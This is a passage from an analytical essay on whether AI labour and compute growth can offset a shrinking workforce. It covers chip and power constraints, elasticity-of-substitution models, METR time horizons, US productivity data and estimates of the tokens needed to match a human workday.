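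Training runs have also grown faster than the stock of chips. Epoch's *AI in 2030* put the growth of training runs at four- to five-fold a year and that of installed capacity at 2.3-fold. Runs could outgrow capacity because a leading run used only about 2.5% of it, so it could take a larger share. AI labour on the scale of a national workforce would need much more than a few per cent of capacity, so it depends far more on how fast the stock of chips grows.

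*AI in 2030* makes a rough estimate of the chips needed to match human remote labour. It multiplies three billion workers by a third, because people work about a third of the time, and by a quarter, the share of tasks that people can do remotely. At one H100 for each remote worker on duty, that comes to 250 million H100-equivalents. The projected stock in 2030 is 600 million, and Epoch assumes that at least half of it, or 300 million, will go to inference. The projection is still on course, since growth of 2.3-fold a year from 20 million at the end of 2025 would bring the stock to about 560 million at the end of 2029.

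The result depends almost entirely on the figure of one H100 per worker, for which Epoch AI gives no evidence. If each virtual worker needed ten H100s, the inference half of the stock would cover only an eighth of the world's remote work. A footnote in the same document puts the requirement at 10^14 operations per second, about a tenth of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, 25 million H100s could do all of the world's remote work.

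There may also be less compute for inference than Epoch assumes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that developers may spend a large part of the new compute on AI research or on simulations that generate data. Still, it predicts that today's AI abilities will become much cheaper. If the compute cost of a fixed task fell four-fold a year, a task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years.

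Decoupling also doesn't require AI to replace all remote work. In Epoch's model, doubling output in half of all remote tasks would raise American GDP by 6% to 10%. A one-off gain of that size would offset 20 to 33 years of the example country's decline of 0.3% a year.

### Whether compute can keep tripling

AI was able to grow quickly in 2025 partly because it was still small enough to draw factory capacity from other kinds of chip, spare electricity from existing grids, and money from other investments. This source of growth runs out as AI's share of each becomes large.

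Power supply could soon limit the growth of compute. The number of operations that AI chips perform per watt has risen by about 28% a year, according to Epoch's 2024 forecast. To triple compute every year at that pace, data centres would have to multiply their power supply by 2.3 annually. Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, they would need about 390 GW three years later, and in early 2029 they would pass 477 GW, the average output of all American power stations in 2023. Money is also limited, since spending that begins at 1% of the world's output would reach 64% after six doublings. Compute therefore can't keep tripling every year for more than a few years unless supplies of power and money grow far faster than they ever have.

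Some writers expect compute to grow fast enough for AI to take over from the workforce. AI labour could design chip factories and power plants and manage their construction, and robots could eventually build them. The new plants would supply chips and electricity for more AI and more robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that large increases in power and chip production would allow further doublings of compute. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages in which AI first directs human workers, then runs fully automated robot factories, and finally uses nanotechnology. They argue that the first stage alone could raise physical output ten-fold within a few years, though they call their work a rough research note and express limited confidence in its conclusions.

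The first stage matters most here because it does not need capable robots. But a country with a shrinking workforce would have to move people from other jobs into construction and manufacturing to carry it out. AI labour could free some office workers for this, if they were willing to retrain and relocate.

The later stages could be faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts by djbinder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how quickly factories could reproduce themselves if machines did all the work, and concludes that the economy could double roughly every year with current production methods. But the American economy could not switch to that path at once, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and raw metal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts a fairly gradual start, since people would have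 to help build the first advanced robots.

AI may greatly expand its own supply chain, but probably not soon enough to prevent a slowdown this decade. The estimates of annual doubling start from full automation, whereas a construction boom in 2027 or 2028 would rely mostly on human crews and existing factories. Shortages of the slowest items to supply, such as EUV tools, memory and grid connections, would also hold it back. Even if the economy doubled every year, compute would not triple every year unless chips took a growing share of the economy or became more efficient.

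A slowdown in compute growth would weaken the case for explosive growth much more than the case for decoupling. Once the example country has the 4.9 million worker-equivalents it needs after ten years, its AI labour has to grow by only about 10% a year, and at 20 million, 2% a year is enough. Chip and power supplies could then grow at the pace of an ordinary industrial boom and still keep total labour from shrinking. A slowdown would be serious if it came while AI labour was still only 1% or 2% of the workforce. The number of chips the world needs to get past that point depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker.

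## The view that work AI cannot do will limit output first

Extra chips help only with work that AI can do. A hospital with unlimited computing still needs people to wash and turn its patients, and if it can't hire enough of them, it will treat fewer patients. Economists call this a *weak-link* argument. If the argument is right, chips and power limit output less than physical work, the supervision that AI requires, and the tasks at which it still fails. Firms may also be slow to adopt AI, but that would only delay the gains, while the other obstacles could cap them.

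### How a fixed input caps output

The sum H + M from the growth-accounting example makes AI labour a perfect stand-in for workers. To relax this, economists use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Let M now stand for all the work that AI can do and P for the work that only people can do, with both equal to 1 at the start. Output is then

Y = [w × P^ρ + (1 − w) × M^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

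Here w is the share of income that people-only work earns at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. If people-only work becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI work, employers raise the ratio of AI work to people-only work by σ%. The sum H + M is the case in which σ is infinite. At σ = 1, the function becomes Y = P^w × M^(1−w), which has the same form as the growth-accounting formula.

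The table shows output when P stays at 1, w is one half and AI work grows.

| AI work (M) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.41 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.72 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 4.48 | 32 | 266 |
| Without limit | 2 | 5.04 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/P + 0.5/M), where P is people-only work and M is AI work. If P stays at 1, output approaches 2 as M grows. The first tenfold increase in AI work raises output by 82%, the next by 9% and the third by 1%. At an elasticity of 2, the third tenfold increase still multiplies output by almost nine. When the elasticity is above 1, people-only work is useful but not essential. At an elasticity of 2, output with no people at all would still be a quarter of M.

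The ceiling also depends on how much work AI can do. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling equals P/w, which is 1.11 if AI can do a tenth of all work and 4 if it can do three-quarters. It rises further if the people whose work AI takes over move into the remaining jobs. When AI does half the work, this doubles P and raises the ceiling from 2 to 4.

As output nears its ceiling, a shrinking workforce lowers it more. With an elasticity of 0.5, equal weights and AI work at 10, a 1% fall in people-only work lowers output by 0.9%. If people-only work shrinks by 0.5% in a year, AI work has to grow by about 5% to keep output constant, or double if it has reached 100.

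Even with a ceiling of 2, unlimited AI work would keep output above its starting level until people-only work had halved, which takes 138 years at a decline of 0.5% a year. If AI can do only a tenth of all work, output stays above that level for 21 years. Weak links could therefore rule out explosive growth and still let AI make up for a shrinking workforce for decades, even without ordinary technological progress.

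### Which elasticity to use

Most of the estimates cited in this debate measure how easily capital and labour replace each other, and none measures how well AI labour replaces people-only work. The best-known figure, an elasticity of 0.7, comes from Oberfield and Raval's work on American manufacturing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, puts the range of economists' estimates at about 0.45 to 0.87 (ρ from −1.2 to −0.15). With equal weights, that range implies that the ceiling on output could be anywhere from about 2 to 100 times its starting level.

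The note gives several reasons not to rely on these estimates. The ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold in the data, so forecasting the effects of a thousandfold increase in AI work means extrapolating far beyond it. The estimates also don't cover workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. And long-run estimates tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that use whatever has become plentiful.

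Forethought was writing about AI research, where the scarce input is instead the compute for experiments, which stays fixed while AI labour grows. For this case, Forethought favours elasticities of substitution between 0.83 and 1, which would let research run at least 30 times faster before fixed compute prevented further speed-up.

Newer evidence also concerns AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and found AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), with no bottleneck yet visible. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse, but that a shortage of compute could still slow progress later.

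In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain per point has been about 9%, though it seems to be rising. They also warn that AI may get better at AI research without improving equally at other valuable work, so these results are weak evidence about work such as hospital care.

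### Physical work in Restrepo's model

Restrepo found that output eventually grows with compute if some finite amount of compute can replace a person at every task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes that assumption for physical work. Moravec's paradox is that perception and movement, which people find easy, take far more computing than the reasoning they find hard.

The paper considers two cases. If compute stops growing at some maximum, people keep an essential physical task whenever replacing them all would take more than that maximum. If compute grows without limit, it eventually covers any finite cost, so people keep the task only if no amount of compute can do it. In that second case the paper assumes an elasticity of 1 between cognitive and physical work, which gives

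growth of output = (1 − b) × growth of compute + b × (growth of labour + growth of labour's productivity)

where b is the share of income that goes to physical work. If b is one half, compute grows by 10% a year, labour shrinks by 0.5% and its productivity does not change, output grows by 4.75% a year. Physical work slows growth here but doesn't cap it. The choice of elasticity is doing the work: at 0.5, the same economy would hit a ceiling.

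In the paper's numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates are not reliable, because the example sets the world's computing capacity at 10^22 operations a year, while the paper's introduction puts it at 10^22 a second, about 30 million times as much. The example also has only about 500,000 workers. With the higher capacity and three billion workers, the paper's other assumptions would give 49 years for physical work, or about 12 if compute grew 2.3-fold a year instead of by 22%. These estimates account only for computing, not for building the robots.

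### The case against explosive growth

In 2023 the economist Matt Clancy debated explosive growth with Tamay Besiroglu, whose paper with Erdil appears above. *The Great Inflection?* defines explosive growth as about 20% a year or more for at least a decade. Clancy put the chance of this at 10% to 20% if AI can do most or all human tasks, and Besiroglu put it at 65%.

Clancy's argument uses a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which researchers must complete every one of an enormous number of tasks to invent new technology. If machines take over half the tasks, that alone does not speed up progress, because the other half take as long as before. If the displaced researchers retrain for the remaining work, each task gets twice the staff and takes half the time, so progress is twice as fast.

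If machines take over 1% of the tasks every year, but each task needs 1% more hours because new ideas get harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2% a year. Clancy thinks this resembles the twentieth century, when machines took over loading ships, assembling cars and doing calculations, but growth did not accelerate. Explosive growth would require automation to go much faster or to cover every task.

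The model implies that if a country's workforce shrinks and its number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year, machines have to take over 1.5% of the tasks each year just to keep growth at 2%.

Besiroglu replied that weak links limit output less rigidly than this. If AI could do 75% of all tasks, he thought a tenfold increase in digital workers might achieve as much as doubling every human input, and that output could eventually rise to 10 to 100 times its current level. The lower end of that range is plausible under the CES function. At an elasticity of 0.5, with a quarter of work left to people, output can rise to at most 4 times its starting level if nobody changes jobs, or 16 times if everyone moves into the remaining work. He also argued that compute can expand much faster than the machines of earlier waves of automation, and that one AI system can take over many tasks at once.

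Some jobs may stay with people because customers want a person to do them. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the American think tank FAI, points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet cafés still employ baristas, whose pay rises as their customers get richer. The essay quotes the economist Charles Jones, who argues that growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". As productivity rises elsewhere, spending shifts towards such work, which then makes up a larger share of the economy.

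These arguments are compatible with decoupling. Clancy thinks growth will very likely pick up once AI spreads through the economy, and FAI expects a temporary speed-up that could be "quite dramatic".

### What AI can now do

The share of work that only people can do can change, and in software it has been shrinking fast. METR tracks this with the *50% time horizon*, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

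The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimates in hours. METR (2026) disclosed in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

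Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a task's length hardly affects its difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. So AI had to handle increasingly difficult tasks for its time horizon to rise from one hour to 27.

Ordinary work is messier than these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's.

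Models are also weaker where judgement matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the results useful. All of these tasks are done at a computer, so a model that can program for three days does not reduce the physical part of a nurse's job.

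Supervision could limit output as AI takes on longer jobs, because AI fails half its attempts at jobs as long as its 50% time horizon, and someone has to find out which attempts failed. If checking takes a tenth of the time the work would have taken a person, one supervisor can oversee at most ten worker-equivalents, however cheap compute becomes. Supervising the 4.9 million worker-equivalents that the example country needs after ten years would then take 490,000 people, which would cancel only a tenth of the gain.

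### Whether output and employment have parted in the United States

The American economy grew by 2.2% in 2025 while employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month, an increase of 0.1% over the year. This gap does not by itself show that decoupling has begun, because similar gaps have been common. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* noted that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

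The figures for 2026 look similar over a full year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) gives these growth rates for businesses outside farming in BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026):

| Period | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026, yearly average | 2.7% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
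| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annualised | 4.9% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year on average since 1947, so growth over the last year was only slightly above normal. The third quarter of 2026 was exceptional, but one quarter is weak evidence of a new trend. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year, so there is no sign there that AI has made physical production more efficient.

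Hiring has stalled at least partly because there are fewer people to hire. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by a million people over the same period, and quotes one economist as saying that employers could not create many jobs because most people who want work already have it.

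BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows that the number of people outside the labour force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November. This suggests that unemployment was not being lowered by workers who gave up looking after AI displaced them.

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *AI and the global economy*, judged that AI had displaced workers only to a limited extent so far, with early signs in places such as call centres. They found that employment in the American sectors most exposed to AI grew about 0.8 percentage points less than in the least exposed over the two years to late 2025.

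Much of the growth in output came from building AI rather than from using it to do work. Building a data centre raises GDP even if its chips never replace any labour. Jason Furman of Harvard estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. The Economist also cited research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero without the effect of such investment.

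Furman's share depends on how much investment one counts as AI-related. Aldasoro and colleagues put American spending on data centres and factories for information technology at 0.8% of GDP. If that grew by 37% in a year, it would add only about 0.3 percentage points to growth, and less after subtracting imported chips.

The boom continued in 2026. Growth rose from an annualised 2.2% in the second quarter to 4.3% in the third, according to the BEA's official release, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) cites an earlier estimate for the third quarter, in which investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4% pace. Consumer spending also rose, so AI investment was not the only source of growth, and chip imports offset part of its contribution.

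AI's own work contributes much less. Generative AI's share of working hours rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, and studies of real workplaces find average productivity gains of 15% to 30%. Multiplying the increase in that share by those gains yields 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth. The Economist considered this estimate almost certainly too high because workers may not use all the time they save productively. However, the usage figures predate the surge in demand for AI agents in early 2026, so they may understate what AI contributes now.

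Most firms had not yet reorganised around AI. In one study that The Economist cited, nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors also gained little until they redesigned their floor plans decades later.

In the macroeconomic studies that Aldasoro and colleagues reviewed, the median estimate is that AI adds 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The estimates vary widely, but the median would more than offset the 0.3 points that the example country loses, even with people still doing most physical work.

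## How much computing a day's work takes

If a day's work takes a million tokens, chips that process a trillion tokens a day can supply a million worker-equivalents. If it takes 100 million tokens, the same chips supply only 10,000. In general,

worker-equivalents = tokens processed per day ÷ tokens per workday

Published figures for the tokens in a workday range from 240,000 to about 30 million, so this number is far more uncertain than the number of chips. The figures differ partly because some work takes more computing than other work, and partly because they include different kinds of token.

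### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated how many people OpenAI's chips could match on tasks that AI could already do. They first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models process each day, both from the company's chips and from its users.

OpenAI has about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, according to the chip-based estimate. Chips that serve users reach 5% to 30% of their peak speed, so together these can perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably uses between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token. Each weight takes two operations, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, and the chips could process roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

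On the user side, ChatGPT probably handled about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Customers who call the model from their own software might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

The number of tokens in a workday is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, which nobody has shown.

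METR's software tasks allow a more direct comparison. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. On that basis, OpenAI could deploy 2.4 to 24 million AI workers.

Denain and colleagues kept both methods because the right exchange rate depends on the task. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person's thinking would. Combining the methods gives a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The METR figures deserve more weight than thinking speed because they measure finished work. But they cover only software, and the calculation assumes that an eight-hour task takes just eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

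Seven million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents is about 15 workers per chip. One chip can do the work of several people because it runs around the clock, or three eight-hour shifts a day, and handles many requests at once.

### The brain as a yardstick

Older estimates, such as Erdil and Besiroglu's, divide computing capacity by that of a human brain. At 10^15 operations per second for each brain, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day are enough for about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as "around 500×" smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times as large. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million, and the article's abstract mentions "tens of millions" of workers, so the 500 may be left over from an earlier version.

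Even a factor of 70 overstates the gap, because the brain method gives each worker 24 hours of computing a day and the token method gives each worker eight. If brain-based workers also worked eight-hour shifts, the same chips would supply about 350,000 of them, a twentieth of the token method's 7 million.

The rest of the gap comes from the number of operations. A brain performing 10^15 operations per second performs 2.9 × 10^19 in eight hours. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 needs between 8 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^18 for eight hours of METR's tasks, or 6 to 360 times fewer. The two need not match, because a brain also has to run a body, and a machine can do some tasks with far fewer operations than a brain, as a pocket calculator does when it divides large numbers.

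The brain's estimated computing power was a reasonable guide when no AI system could finish an hour's work, because nobody could measure how much computing such work would take. It may still be useful for work that AI can't do yet, but for software and office analysis, measurements of the computing that AI systems use are better.

### What agents use on real work

*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) compares the token bills for tasks done by AI agents at SemiAnalysis, the chip-industry research firm where the three work, with the cost of having people do them. The tasks included building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards, and the firm mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison roughly implies that eight hours of an analyst's work cost $7 to $30 in tokens. At an average price of $0.99 per million, that is about 7 to 30 million tokens,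 with 15 million as a reasonable middle value.

Fifteen million is 60 times as many tokens as a person thinks in a day by Epoch AI's count. But most of them are history that the agent rereads at every step. Nishball and colleagues reported that the firm's agents read about 300 tokens for each one they wrote, and that more than 90% of the input came from the cache. A share of 91% reproduces their average price, and a workday then breaks down as follows:

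| Kind of token | Tokens per workday | Price per million | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cached input | 13.6 million | $0.50 | $6.80 |
| New input | 1.35 million | $5.00 | $6.75 |
| Output | 0.05 million | $25.00 | $1.25 |
| Total | 15 million | $0.99 | $14.80 |

Processing new input mostly uses the chips' arithmetic capacity, while generating output mostly uses their memory speed. For cached input, the chips only read stored results from memory, without using the model's weights.

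*Agentic-imodels* (2026), a study in which AI agents develop data-analysis tools, lists cache reads separately because, according to the paper, they make up most of the raw totals but do not represent a comparable amount of computing.

Prices reflect the differences only roughly. Anthropic charges a tenth of its normal input price for cached input, while Google charges a twentieth for its Gemini 4 models, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. Both charge five times the input price for output. A LessWrong forum post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, estimates that for models like Opus, an output token costs 16 to 20 times as much to serve as an input token. If so, the 50,000 output tokens in the table use as much computing as 0.8 to 1 million tokens of new input, although they make up only 8% of the bill.

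Mixing up the kinds can change a count of workers tenfold. Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens a day leave out most cached input, since the chip-based estimate counts only tokens that pass through the weights. Dividing 19 trillion by 15 million gives 1.3 million workers, but nine-tenths of those 15 million are cached. Dividing by the 1.4 million tokens that are new or written gives 14 million workers, well inside the range from METR's tasks. (This is still rough, because a token of Opus 4.7 and a token of GPT-5 need different amounts of computing.)

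*AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions of AI agents, found a mix similar to SemiAnalysis's, with input making up 99.1% of all tokens and 94.6% of that input coming from the cache. Its tasks took from 52,000 to 8.4 million tokens.

### How far to trust 15 million tokens

METR's tests give similar totals. On RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks, agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in an eight-hour run, according to a passage quoted in Milkweed's *Compute as People*. Each run cost about $123, compared with $1,855 for a human expert. A full run may have replaced less than a day's human work, however, because agents did better than people on RE-Bench with small time budgets and worse with large ones, as METR later pointed out.

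In late 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. The model's 50% time horizon, the length of task in human working time that it is expected to complete half the time, was 2 hours 42 minutes. Scaling in proportion to an eight-hour day raises the 5 million tokens to about 15 million and the 32 million to about 95 million.

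These are spending limits, however. A limit has to cover the most expensive task that the model solves, and most tasks take less. The hourly rates that Ord worked out from METR's chart are probably too high for the same reason, since they divide a spending limit by a time horizon. METR also cautions against comparing token totals between models, because its software used more tokens per action with this one.

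SemiAnalysis's own token use is harder to reconcile with a figure of 15 million tokens per workday of AI labour. The firm uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, or about 240 million per working day. At 15 million tokens per workday, that would equal 16 extra analysts for every employee. If the agents only doubled what each employee gets done, a workday of AI labour would take 240 million tokens.

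The true figure is probably between the two estimates. Some employees use more than 100 billion tokens a month, which pulls up the average, and people give cheap agents plenty of work that they would never have paid an analyst to do. But the firm published costs for only a handful of tasks, which it chose itself. Fifteen million tokens is a reasonable estimate for office tasks that suit AI well, and 240 million is a cautious one for everything a firm does with agents.

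At $50 an hour, a person costs $400 a day. That buys about 400 million tokens at SemiAnalysis's average price, which puts Flight's boundary at about 400 million tokens for a day's work. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that few tasks come near this boundary. On the evidence so far, agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all.

Some work also needs a lot of computing besides tokens. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, the agents could run experiments on four H100 servers, and METR found that these experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Research of this kind can therefore cost three to ten times as much as its tokens alone, while an analyst's spreadsheet needs almost no computing beyond the tokens.

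### Other counts of AI workers

Milkweed estimated that half an hour on an H100 could replace an hour of expert work, on tasks that models already solve. In METR's data, about $80 of tokens matched 13 hours of human labour, or about $6 an hour. Amazon charged about $12 an hour for an H100, so $6 would buy half an hour. Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024 came to about 4 million H100-equivalents, so they could match 8 million people working at the same time, under 1% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers. The result depends heavily on Amazon's price. At $3 an hour, $6 would buy two hours on an H100, and the same chips would match only 2 million people.

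*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an essay from March 2026, reached a similar number by a different method. It assumed that 3.6 million Nvidia H200 chips were running models and that every eight could serve 15 "digital employees", for a total of 6.8 million. It also calculated that the available power could support 15.4 million, at 650 watts each, and so concluded that chips were scarcer than power. Its estimate of the chips in use is close to the figure of about 3 million H100-equivalents serving users at the end of 2025, but its estimate of the world's total stock, 6 million, is far too low.

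The essay's digital employee differs from a worker-equivalent, though. It writes 100 tokens a second without a break, or 2.9 million in eight hours, nearly 60 times the output in SemiAnalysis's workday. The essay acknowledges that such an employee could do 10 to 100 times as much as a person when the work is writing code or documents. It also assumes that processing input takes no computing. On that assumption, the essay's 3.6 million chips could produce enough output for more than a billion of SemiAnalysis's workdays every day. But new input makes up nearly half of SemiAnalysis's bill, so a count based on output alone cannot work for agents that mostly read.

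The counts also differ in whether a worker occupies a chip all day or only for a shift. The last column of the table converts them to the number of eight-hour workdays that one chip supplies in 24 hours.

| Count | Chips running models | Workers | Workdays per chip per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, tokens | 480,000 | 7 million | 15 |
| Epoch AI, brain operations | 480,000 | 100,000 at once | 0.7 |
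| Milkweed | 4 million | 8 million at once | 6 |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | 3.6 million | 6.8 million at once | 6 |
| *AI in 2030* | 300 million | 300 million at once | 3 |

Another check uses SemiAnalysis's data, from which Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic keeps over 70% of its inference revenue after paying for computing. A workday that sells for about $15 would then cost Anthropic about $4.50, enough for an hour and a half on a chip at $3 an hour. One chip could supply 16 such workdays a day, close to Epoch AI's 15. If a workday takes 240 million tokens, the cautious figure, a chip could supply only one a day.

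The example country loses 500,000 workers in the first year, so doing their work with AI would take between about 31,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which estimate is used. Even the larger number is only 2.5% of the chips sold up to the end of 2025. These figures cover one country and only the tasks that AI can do.

### The falling cost of a fixed task

The price of having AI do a given task has fallen very quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) put the fall at 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five tests since 2023. In August 2026, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* used measured costs per task to calculate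 that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

Only part of this saving frees up chips, because prices also fall when chips become cheaper or providers accept smaller profits. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which many companies compete to offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement, from better models and software, was about threefold a year.

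*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of 3.2-fold a year from the same line of research, based on a test of graduate-level science questions. The rate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. According to the paper, developers can also reduce the computing needed to run a model by using more to train it. A tenfold reduction takes 10 to 100 times as much training computing, which comes out of the same stock of chips.

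With efficiency tripling each year, the same chips can do nine times as much of today's work after two years. Milkweed assumed that costs would fall tenfold a year and concluded that there would be enough compute for 1% of knowledge work in 2025, 10% in 2026 and all of it in 2027. A tenfold fall in price overstates the saving in computing, but the forecast also leaves out growth in the number of chips. If chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the amount of work the chips can do grows 7.5-fold a year, and the hundredfold increase from 1% to all knowledge work takes 2.3 years instead of two.

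Prices can also overstate how much computing a model needs. Nishball and colleagues reported that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% within months, so its costs fell faster than its prices. When Google launched the cheapest Gemini 4 model, it had already scheduled the prices of two larger ones to double on 1 December 2026, according to Willison, but that does not mean they need twice as much computing.

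Better chips and software have greatly increased the number of tokens each chip can produce. In tests that Nishball and colleagues cite, three software improvements raised one Nvidia B300 chip's output from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens a second on the same open model. The best set-up of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips produced 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best set-up of H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, although a GB300 costs only about 70% more to own and run.

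Newer models also often need fewer tokens for a task. In a comparison by Tunguz, Gemini 3 used 74% fewer than Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5.4 used 25% fewer than GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 used 76% fewer than Sonnet, a cheaper Claude model. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus 4.5 cost a third as much per token as the previous Opus model. Anthropic's Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus, but SemiAnalysis notes that Mythos uses fewer tokens per problem, which cancels much of the difference.

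Opus 4.7, by contrast, used 47% more tokens than Opus 4.6, mainly because it had a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic estimated that the same text could come to as much as 35% more tokens, and Jellyfish Research's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* notes that some users measured 46%. Because the amount of text in a token can change from one version of a model to the next, comparisons over time should use the cost of a finished task.

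### Harder tasks, retries and checking

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models on tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as fixed tasks became cheaper. These models were bigger and did more reasoning before answering.

As tasks get longer, the computing needed to replace a day of human work rises only if token use grows faster than the time a person would need. An agent that uses twice as many tokens on a task that would take a person twice as long uses the same number of tokens per workday. A model with the 27-hour time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured could therefore use 27 times as many tokens on a 27-hour task as a model with a one-hour horizon uses on a one-hour task, without using more per workday. Rereading a long history and making failed attempts both make token use grow faster than human working time.

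In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems to measure how much agents waste. The most expensive run on a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Success rates rose a little from the cheapest runs to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

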